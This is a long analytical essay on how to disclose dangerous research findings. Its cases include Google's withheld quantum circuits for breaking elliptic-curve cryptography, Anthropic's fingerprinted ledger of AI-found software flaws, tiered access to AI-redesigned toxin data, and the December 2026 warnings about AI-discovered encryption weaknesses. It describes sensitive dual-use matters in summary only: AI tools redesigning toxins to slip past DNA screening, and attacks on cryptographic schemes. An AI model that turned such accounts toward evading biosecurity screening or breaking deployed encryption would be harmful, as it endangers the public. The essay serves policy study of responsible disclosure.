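On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper appeared, one researcher at the University of Rennes matched the secret circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) includes complete designs and the code to build them. The table compares the two sets of results, with the same overhead included for both in the qubit counts and the last column.

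| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per step | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,191 | 2.70 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,208 | 2.39 million | 72 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,441 | 2.10 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,462 | 1.86 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's designs need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly 10% fewer gates than Google's. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in gates as 6.5% to 10%, slightly less than the 11% per step that its table implies. Comparing Schrottenloher's 58 million gates with Google's headline figure of 70 million would exaggerate the reduction, because Google rounded up generously.

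It is less certain that the new circuits were better than Google's real ones. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) points out that Google published upper limits on the resources its circuits needed, rather than the actual amounts, and that the two teams counted gates somewhat differently. However, Gidney, who knew the hidden circuits, congratulated Schrottenloher on improving the gate count "a little bit".

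The method came mainly from earlier published work, though Google's published figures probably helped. Schrottenloher credits the central idea to an earlier paper, and Gidney identifies the leak as work that Google's own team had published some months before on a different problem. Both problems depend on the same resource-intensive kind of multiplication, so a technique for one also improved the other. Gidney and his colleagues knew that anyone who read their earlier papers might "put two and two together", which is the risk the mosaic argument describes.

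The announcement also helped by showing that the effort would be worthwhile and roughly how far the required resources could fall. It revealed that Google had used the standard version of the attack, which let Schrottenloher concentrate on one step. But nobody can say how long the work would have taken without the announcement, because Schrottenloher was already among the leading researchers in the field. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, notes that Schrottenloher had also helped to design the circuit with the fewest qubits, though it needed far more gates.

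Gidney wrote that a public challenge to improve the same step was a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on this step in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents built on one another's results. Each design's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the lowest score was 1.50 billion, about half the 2.99 billion calculated from Google's published limits.

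That comparison overstates the contest's result, because the contest's rules made the step easier than it is in a real attack. A version adapted to the real attack scored about 1.96 billion, a third below Google's limit. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote Google's paper and then the contest paper, so at least one person involved in the secrecy later helped organise or document the open search.

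### What two months of secrecy achieved

The secrecy protected nobody during those 63 days, because no machine could run the attack in March 2026 or in June. It could have helped only if it had lasted until such a machine existed, or at least until defenders had replaced most of the vulnerable systems. Google's target for replacing its systems is 2029.

In the uplift formula, R was close to 100% for those two months, but the uplift from the full text was almost zero. Once Schrottenloher published, R fell to about zero for any future attacker. Gidney had written that the team did not expect the method to stay secret through the year. Aaronson had predicted in April that other groups might soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed.

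Gidney now thinks that researchers "should just publish openly". He gives three reasons not to prove a result while keeping the method secret. Announcing a secret draws attention, and in a field as small as quantum computing it could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it, and Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. The proof also identifies the people who have the secret, so a criminal or a government knows whom to threaten. That danger was slight here, since a stolen circuit would have been useless without a quantum computer to run it, but it would be serious for a secret someone could use at once.

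His conclusion is convincing for this case but may be too broad. The unpublished method was unusually easy to rebuild because the main idea was already public and a few specialists could test their guesses on ordinary computers. A method that depended on scarce equipment or an idea that wasn't public might stay hidden much longer. One reproduction also cannot show how quickly a less capable group would have succeeded.

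### Fingerprints for unpatched flaws

Anthropic used fingerprints for a different purpose in April 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview model had found many security flaws that software makers had not yet fixed. In a post about the model, Anthropic published fingerprints of reports and attack programs for flaws in web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and other software, and promised to release the files after the flaws were fixed. It acknowledged that the files "could be empty", because the fingerprints proved nothing about their contents.

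Readers therefore had to trust Anthropic at first, whereas Google's readers could check a proof. But fingerprints were easy to produce and worked for any kind of document. They also suited Anthropic's plan, because the software's maintainers, who most needed the details, could receive the reports privately.

According to Anthropic (2026), the company's public ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. It had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, about 12%. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's findings and confirmed 94% as real, but many of the reported flaws had not gone through that review, so some may be false alarms.

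The ledger reveals information in stages. Before the maintainers receive a report, it shows only the fingerprint and a date. Once they have the report, it adds the status and an estimate of the flaw's severity. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. This gives attackers less information than the April post, which mentioned specific kinds of software. In Liu and colleagues' tests, being told where to look helped the AI agents more than any other hint.

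Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry once its details are public. The reader downloads the original record, computes its fingerprint and compares it with the one in the ledger. The record includes a description of the flaw and steps to reproduce it, so a match shows that the company did not rewrite its claim afterwards.

Two weaknesses remain. First, someone could publish thousands of fingerprints and reveal only the few that turned out to be right. Anthropic reduces this risk by never deleting a fingerprint and by marking entries that it withdraws or finds to be duplicates. Second, the dates come from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day the fingerprint was published. An outsider can be sure only that the company had the record by the day of publication.

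Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of 30 days for sharing details of the more serious flaws publicly and 45 days for the rest, though the release of a fix can also trigger disclosure. Google's circuits had no comparable fix to wait for. Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a repair is important, but cannot replace eventually releasing the details defenders need. A fingerprint with a release date is better in this respect, but it depends on the author keeping to the date.

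### AI findings that would suit a proof

A zero-knowledge proof is possible when a program can check the finding, and practical when the check is short enough. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the check, which is partly why Google proved only one step of the attack.

Software flaws are good candidates for this kind of proof because a program can simulate the vulnerable software and confirm that a secret input breaks it. Babbush and colleagues say that others had already tried this with known flaws. The approach could also work for a faster algorithm if a program can test its answers and count its steps, as with Google's circuits. An AI company could also prove that it has a computer-checked proof of a theorem without revealing the proof.

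Claims about AI models are harder to prove. A company could in principle prove that a hidden model reached a certain score on a fixed test, but it would have to prove every calculation the model made. Letting outsiders use the model is much simpler, and that is how people confirmed that OpenAI's o1 could do what the company said. To prove that a secret training method produced the model, the proof would have to cover the whole training run, which takes vastly more computing than one test. For now, the company could realistically publish only a fingerprint of the method.

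No proof of this kind can establish what happened in a laboratory or a human trial. A program can confirm that the averages in a data file are correct, but not that the participants existed. Arnon's team could perhaps have proved how closely its secret botulinum sequence resembled each known toxin. Without receiving the sequence, Rummel could then have tested his suspicion that the toxin was a hybrid. But the proof could not have shown that the antitoxins failed in mice, the claim that misled people.

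The findings that best suit a zero-knowledge proof are also among the easiest for others to rediscover. If a program can check a secret solution, rivals can use a similar program to check their own attempts, and AI agents can make thousands of them. Long and colleagues recommend open contests for this kind of problem. An AI company that proves it has such a result should therefore expect others to find it soon, and use the time before then to give the details to people who can prepare a defence.

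## Giving full details only to vetted readers

The NSABB's plan to redact the H5N1 papers depended on getting the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. According to a National Academies timeline, the US government was working on a way to give them secure access. By March 2012 it still had no workable system, which is partly why the board abandoned redaction.

Part of the problem was legal, because export rules covered the passages to be cut. Classifying the papers instead would have barred most of the world's flu researchers, who had no American security clearance, from reading them. Even the submissions had crossed borders, since each team had done its experiments in one country and sent its paper to a journal in another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013).

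Officials also had to decide who needed the mutation data. Some of the laboratories that could use it most were in countries where H5N1 was already widespread. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a worry that other countries would think the United States was withholding health information, which could damage the cooperation that flu monitoring depends on. The board's members disagreed about publishing Fouchier's paper, but both sides agreed on a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive findings with selected readers.

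### How tiered access works

Tiered access lets defenders who pass a check keep the detail that redaction takes from everyone. A typical scheme has six steps:

1. The authors sort their material by how much each part would help an attacker.
2. A researcher who wants a restricted part applies to whoever holds it, giving a name, an employer and a purpose.
3. A committee checks the application, or the applicant's employer vouches for it.
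4. The approved reader signs an agreement not to pass the material on.
5. The holder keeps track of use through reports, renewals or computer logs.
6. The restriction ends on a set date, or when the danger has passed.

Medical researchers already use much of this system to protect patients' privacy. Under the NIH's *Data Use Certification Agreement*, which covers genetic data, the lead researcher and their institution take on obligations, and a committee approves the request for access. Trainees and other staff can then use the data under supervision.

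The use of a tool is easier to track than the use of a document. An owner who runs an AI model on their own servers can log every request, whereas someone who shares a file usually learns only what the people who download it choose to report. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching access to each tool's risk, partly because managed access allows oversight of its use. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the checks that banks use against money laundering. Under this proposal, research institutions would vouch for their staff, and tool operators would watch for suspicious use.

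### AI-redesigned proteins

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could produce a dangerous protein. In the leading AI case, which began in 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that major companies' software missed nearly all the new versions. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, read their paper at a workshop that October and advised them not to distribute it. McKelvey later argued, in the RAND paper he co-wrote, that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume.

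The team told defenders first, as software-security researchers do. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers for ten months. Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested the fixes on 72 proteins instead of one. In July 2024 it described the weakness and the fix to an industry consortium that now has more than 40 members.

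Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the work in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They reported that the fixes greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to keep their original function. The updated software flagged about 97% of these on average. The team used computer predictions to judge which proteins would still work, so the percentage depends on how accurate those predictions were.

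Deciding what to publish took about a year and a half, far longer than the first fix. Some experts wanted full openness and others strict secrecy. *Science*'s reviewers then asked for some of the sensitive details the authors had left out, so the authors placed those details with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, in three restricted tiers.

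| Material | Who can get it | What it might save an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Anyone | Little, in the authors' judgement |
| The redesigned sequences | Vetted readers | Some work, though public tools can produce similar ones |
| The sequences, with the screening results for each | Vetted readers | More work |
| The software that ties the tools together | Vetted readers | The work of building it |

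Applicants give their identity, employer and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in the podcast that the rules focus on reasons to refuse people and that most applicants should be able to get access. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable employer or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and a chance to reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms.

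This approach let the authors publish more than they had at first. Alexanian said the *Science* paper restored a lot of information missing from the December 2024 preprint. The authors had considered whether each item would help someone who already had the public tools, which is the baseline the uplift formula requires. Much of what they had cut turned out to add little to what such a person could do.

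The scheme avoided some of the difficulties that arose with the H5N1 data in 2012. The people who most urgently needed the details were a few dozen companies that already met in a consortium, whereas the H5N1 data mattered to health laboratories around the world. The researchers also had almost two years and a private body to hold the files. But moving data to a nonprofit does not exempt it from export rules, which could still restrict a similar scheme for a virus.

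*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a harder test of four of the updated screening programs. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better. IBBIS holds this study's data too. Largely the same team did both studies, so the second is little evidence that outsiders can get the restricted data and use them for defence.

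### Deciding what to restrict

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a procedure for RAND's own biosecurity centre. Researchers complete a short form before a project starts and a longer one within its first eight weeks, then repeat both at the end. They score the likelihood and the severity of misuse from 1 to 5. A five-by-five grid turns the average scores into one of four recommendations:

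- publish everything;
- publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data;
- release nothing publicly and share the results only with selected people who need them;
- do not do the research.

A team whose project scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for example, would publish without the methods. Atanda and colleagues warn that such grids can hide large differences, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance may get the same score. If the harms are equally severe, the expected damage differs by a factor of 100.

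The grid also has no standard result that matches what Wittmann's team did, which was to publish a redacted paper and give vetted readers access to the rest. Managers can add other measures, but a team that followed the grid literally would withhold the methods of a moderately risky paper from everyone.

Navaie's disclosure ladder for AI safety research has a separate step for vetted access, in which researchers would give sensitive material to outsiders who try to repeat a result or break a safety claim. This seems to be needed, because in a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent test of its central claim. However, the sample was tiny and only one person coded the papers.

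| | Atanda and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The centre's managers, with expert advice in hard cases | A named committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and, usually, an outside expert |
| What the public sees | Perhaps anonymised summaries or statistics | A log entry with the kind of material withheld, the level of restriction and the committee's names |
| Next review | The end of the project | A date or condition that the committee sets in advance |
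| Appeal | No formal appeal, though researchers can give feedback | A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case |

RAND's procedure catches problems earlier, while researchers can still change the project. Navaie's makes it harder to hide embarrassing or commercially valuable results behind a claim of danger. But a public log adds to the attention hazard, and it names people who know the secret, which was one of Gidney's objections to publishing proofs of hidden results. A log could reduce both problems by describing the material in very general terms and naming only reviewers who have not kept copies.

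Neither procedure has a record of preventing harm. Atanda and colleagues tried their questions on RAND projects and in a tabletop exercise. Such trials can show that people can fill in the forms, but not that they make good decisions.

### Sharing among AI safety institutes

Governments face similar choices about what to tell one another. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes (now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) should share with an international network of such bodies. Thurnherr proposes sorting information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems.

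| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Detailed testing methods | Test results for unreleased models |
| Testing software | Test results for released models | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Early safety research and forecasts | Model weights and training secrets |
| Lessons on running an institute | | Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

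Detailed testing methods are in the middle column because testers and attackers can both use them to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Thurnherr adds that leaked test results could point rivals towards research they had not thought promising, so rivals could learn what is feasible even without the methods. An institute could still share items from the last column with a single trusted ally.

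Company secrets get so much weight because the institutes depend on AI companies' cooperation. A company whose secrets leak may stop giving the institutes early access to its models, unless the law requires that access. The institutes would then know less about the dangers they want to warn others about. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and need splitting. For example, a table of scores from a dangerous-capability test might be safe to share even when the test's questions are not.

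### Leaks

Every additional reader adds to the risk of a leak. In an invented example, each vetted reader has a 0.5% chance per year of letting the full text reach attackers, independently of the other readers. With n readers, the chance that the text stays secret for t years is 0.995 to the power of n × t. The last column is based on the redaction from the first invented example, which removed 77% of the uplift, and on the assumption that the redaction removes none of it after a leak.

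| Vetted readers | Chance of a leak within five years | Expected share of uplift removed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77% |
| 10 | 22% | 60% |
| 100 | 92% | 6% |

The last figure is probably too pessimistic, because a real leak might reach only a few attackers. But the first few specialists are likely to do most of the defensive work, while each later reader adds about as much risk as the first. So very few people should have access to the most dangerous tier, even if hundreds could pass the check.

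Vetting can reduce the chance that any one reader leaks the text, but not to zero. Klaus Fuchs passed official security checks before he gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb. Attackers can also hack an honest reader's computer. One of the experts RAND consulted thought it very hard to control where information goes once a government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need it.

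### Who gets left out

Committees find it easiest to approve senior people at well-known institutions. FITBIR's *Access Data*, which sets the rules for an American database of brain-injury research, requires applicants to be permanent employees at about the level of a tenure-track professor. Postdoctoral researchers and trainees cannot apply themselves, but a senior colleague can include them in a request. This is a minor nuisance at a large university, but independent researchers have no senior colleague to include them.

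Feldman and colleagues' proposal could have the same effect, because a small laboratory may have no institution that tool operators trust to vouch for it. Such a rule would have hindered H5N1 monitoring if it had excluded laboratories in poorer countries with frequent outbreaks. Andreas Rummel's experience with the botulinum sequence shows that even an established specialist can be refused when the person holding the data has no duty to explain the refusal.

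IBBIS partly deals with this by accepting applicants who don't belong to an institution and giving reasons for refusals. Publishing the number of applications and refusals by country and type of employer would let outsiders check whether the rules work as intended.

### Restrictions that never end

Horvitz described the IBBIS scheme as "a perpetual gatekeeping strategy". Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. This protects researchers from the problem Casadevall and colleagues raised about the botulinum data, which was that the data might not be preserved. But permanent funding also means there is one less occasion to ask whether the restriction is still necessary.

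The scheme allows IBBIS to release material when the risks subside, so someone has to recognize when that happens. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part in the project, pointed out in October 2025 that the project's design tools were already two years old. As public tools improve, attackers can make similar sequences themselves and gain less from the restricted ones. The screening results may stay sensitive for longer if some companies are slow to update their software.

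Navaie's review dates are a better default, because those who favour secrecy must justify it again at each review. Releasing the details automatically on a set date would be riskier, because a defence might not exist yet. Under Navaie's rules, outsiders can challenge a restriction that continues past its review date.

### Cryptography papers after 1981

In 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked two AI companies to pause cryptography research. It had tried a milder approach in 1981, after university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods that it feared would help foreign governments protect their messages. A group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, a panel would advise on disputes, and authors could ignore the advice. One member of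 the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978, the government had imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions, then withdrawn it after protests.

The NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it received, and open research on cryptography grew quickly. The best-known objection failed because of a leak. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox, a large government contractor, not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed such secrecy, and Gilmore posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

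The arrangement fell short of tiered access because it had no procedure for giving a suppressed paper to outside specialists who might need it. In 1991 two outside specialists, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published attacks on some versions of one of Merkle's ciphers. If Merkle's paper had stayed secret, Xerox could have unknowingly sold products that used a weak version.

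## What defenders lose when a warning omits the details

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods in full. In November it showed another result to outside experts before publishing it. In December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in encryption that people actually use, but withheld almost everything else about them. Because these similar findings came out so differently within a few months, comparing them shows fairly well what defenders can do with each amount of detail.

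Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The two older families, both widely used, are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the target of Google's secret circuits. A large quantum computer could break either, so NIST, the American standards agency, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

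### Full publication in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack cuts the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on that version but still completely impractical, and it doesn't work on full AES.

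Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. In July it released two full papers, code that demonstrates the attack, and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours later, having already had weeks to check the mathematics.

The designers needed the details to make that decision. If Anthropic had announced only that some candidate was weaker than people thought, NIST would have had to suspect all of them. Even with the full text, two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptographer, took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES result was correct. Attackers gained almost nothing, since nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES cipher was unaffected. U in the uplift formula was therefore close to zero, and redaction could hardly have lowered it.

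Anthropic ended its post by asking what researchers should do when a model finds a weakness with immediate effects in the real world.

### Expert review in November

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic privately shared findings about lattice cryptography with several cryptographers in November. On 26 November, *Nature* published an article speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and two days later *The Guardian* described rumours of major findings at AI companies. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt obliged to tell customers that it knew of no immediate practical threat.

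That weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose and respond to possible breaks in encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, counted 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry. The site listed a statement as "Forthcoming", and many people took this as a sign of disaster. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to hint at anything.

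Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November. The review group, which had seen them beforehand, judged that the new attack would need more computation than known attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It advised everyone to keep moving to those standards. The attack also requires a large quantum computer.

Defenders therefore had a specific answer from specialists who had read the work on the day of publication, and other specialists could check that answer. But the private review took time, and rumours spread while outsiders waited. Bostrom's point about visible concealment seems to apply to visible preparation too, since people inferred from the group's existence that it must be reviewing something terrible.

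### The warning of 2 December

On 30 November *The Information* also reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break encryption. A security blogger's timeline of the week, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), quotes his fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

Two days later, the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography and published technical guidance. In a joint statement the same day, it and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several widely used methods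 without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. None of those methods had been approved for national security systems.

The NSA's notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile that description with the joint statement. The two are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the NSA was also counting the danger from quantum computers. But readers had to work that out themselves, and the timing made it harder, because the government said on Wednesday that something had affected today's encryption, after independent cryptographers had said on Monday that the lattice result had not.

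Many people assumed that both announcements concerned the same discovery. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) introduced the NSA's advice as following Anthropic's lattice disclosure, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies meant that research. Anyone who believed the agencies meant it had a reason to distrust ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards the government wanted people to adopt.

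The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the findings. The two companies confirmed this in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

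This last fact would have been very useful to defenders three days earlier. Attackers would have learned little from it, because the government was already recommending the lattice standards as the remedy.

### Reading the guidance for clues

Within hours of the NSA's notice, outsiders were trying to deduce the missing algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, relied mainly on the guidance's list of methods to look for, which included the smaller curves but left out two larger ones. The guidance also still allowed RSA in some places.

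Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The agency had already preferred the larger curve and longer RSA keys in its earlier guidance, so the list might have looked the same without any discovery. Hurst thought readers could not settle the question from the public wording.

Other readers reached even more varied conclusions. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, summed up the interpretations as "All cryptography is broken", "Everything is fine" and "It depends". Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told engineers to assume that RSA was affected too. Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called "not very clear".

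On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November. If the report is right, Valsorda identified the correct family on the first day, though not necessarily the correct members of it. The report also gave approximate dates, which the companies had declined to give two days earlier.

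Defenders had to know what to replace, so any useful advice was likely to reveal the name of the affected family. That made the name much harder to protect than the botulinum sequence, which nobody could have deduced. But nothing in these reports suggests that the method of attack has leaked.

### What defenders could and could not do

The warning was enough to justify moving to post-quantum cryptography sooner. Operators could list where they used older methods, switch on post-quantum options where their software had them, and find equipment they could not update. Google and Mozilla announced they would speed up their transitions, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Buyers could also act at once, since anything they bought with the older methods might remain in use for years. Existing rules required new purchases for American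 national security systems to be quantum-resistant from 1 January.

Hurst argued that operators could know what to do without knowing which reading was right. That is true of the general direction, but most organisations cannot replace everything at once, and the warning did little to help them decide what to replace first.

Defenders had difficulty judging how urgently to act. If breaking each key takes a government's largest computers a year, the attack endangers a few extremely valuable keys, but if a laptop can do it, nearly everybody is at risk. The official statements ruled out an "immediate and widespread" threat but didn't estimate how much computing power an attack would need. Google's team had published such estimates when it withheld its quantum circuits. When asked how much the most common curve had been weakened, int08h answered "No idea". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre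 wanted organisations with sensitive data to hurry, but advised most others to take a measured approach.

Operators also could not tell which uses of cryptography to fix first. While quantum computers were the only concern, many operators prioritized secret messages, because an enemy can record those now and decrypt them later. Digital signatures, which prove that a software update or a payment is genuine, could wait, since nobody could forge one without a large enough quantum computer. If an attack runs on ordinary computers, forged signatures are a danger as soon as someone has the method. Valsorda thought this likely and moved signatures from "later" to "now", but operators had to take that on trust from a blog post.

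Defenders also could not tell which temporary fixes would help. Switching to a larger curve or to RSA is often quicker than moving fully to post-quantum methods. Valsorda thought either might work as a stopgap, while Prince had initially warned against trusting RSA. int08h wondered whether the weakness also affected other curves and several specialised schemes built on them.

In an invented example, a company has 20 systems, five of which use a weakened method, and it can replace one system a month. The table gives the total time that the five weak systems keep running while attackers know how to exploit them, in system-months, averaged over the possible orders of replacement.

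| What the company knows | Attackers have the method at once | After 3 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which five systems are weak | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| That the five are among ten suspects | 27.5 | 14 | 0 |
| Only that some systems are weak | 52.5 | 38.3 | 13.8 |

Full publication gives the top left figure of 15, because the company and the attackers both learn everything on the first day. A completely vague warning does better than full publication only if attackers need about ten months to work out the method. If they need three months, the vague warning leaves the company exposed for more than twice as long. Naming the weak method while hiding the attack does best in every case except when the name alone gives the attack away.

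The NSA's list was probably closest to the middle row, if Valsorda read it correctly. If Hurst was right that the list was routine, it may have directed people to the wrong systems. A company that started with ten suspects and found none of them weak would face up to 77.5 system-months of exposure, which is worse than choosing at random.

The example leaves out one strong reason for secrecy. Replacing a system protects its future messages but not the ones an enemy has already recorded. Each month that the enemy lacks the method helps protect those recorded messages, and no advice to defenders can make up for releasing it.

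### Mixed messages and falling prices

*The world is not ending*, an Axios article of 5 December (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), describes a chaotic week of warnings that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The joint statement that Saturday was partly an attempt to calm people. A US official added that bank accounts were safe and that nobody needed to hoard food.

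Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, blames a disclosure on Friday for a fall of more than 20% in bitcoin and 15% in Ethereum. But Constantin reported bitcoin at a two-year low on Thursday morning, so at least part of the fall came before the disclosure. By then investors had seen a week of rumours, the lattice papers, the report about OpenAI's instructions to its staff, the NSA's notice and Prince's posts. Nobody can separate the effects of these from one another or from whatever else moved the market.

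It is even harder to say how much of the fall was due to vagueness. A detailed paper might have driven the price down further if it had proved that bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures were weak, but owners would have been spared a loss if it had shown that bitcoin's curve was unaffected. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' statement, then lost that gain the same afternoon. The statement did not address whether bitcoin was affected, which may be why the recovery didn't last.

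Confusion does harm even if prices recover. Some organisations probably rushed to replace systems that were safe, and others may have decided that the whole affair was hype. No one has yet measured either effect.

### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and are adding safeguards to stop those models from helping develop new attacks. Vulnerable systems take years to replace, and attackers could use a published method until then. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

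VandeHei also writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This supports withholding the method, because the details, unlike Google's circuits, could be useful on machines that already exist. But it also suggests that the attackers best placed to use them are wealthy governments, which employ excellent mathematicians and have the best chance of working out the details unaided. In the uplift formula, U may be large for those governments while R is small. Secrecy would then mainly hold back criminals and poorer states, if the attack becomes cheap enough for them.

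Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts the need for secrecy about some details. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) calls responsible disclosure essential, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and prepare a defence, but she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust encryption because experts have spent decades openly attacking it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers with no such interest have long held the same view.

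Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, so she and the companies mostly agree. Her main disagreement is with the government. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration had asked the AI companies to pause this research. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Wheatley says Anthropic paused in October and OpenAI and Google in November, but also says the order to stop came in the week of the public warning. The companies' statement does not mention a pause.

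The NSA is reportedly considering going further. Wheatley, citing Reuters, says it wants researchers to hold security clearances before they continue, and wants to see new code-breaking discoveries first. Many of the companies' researchers are foreign and could lose access to their own work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubts that any government can keep a monopoly over mathematics. He also points out that the NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so outsiders cannot know which job its advice serves.

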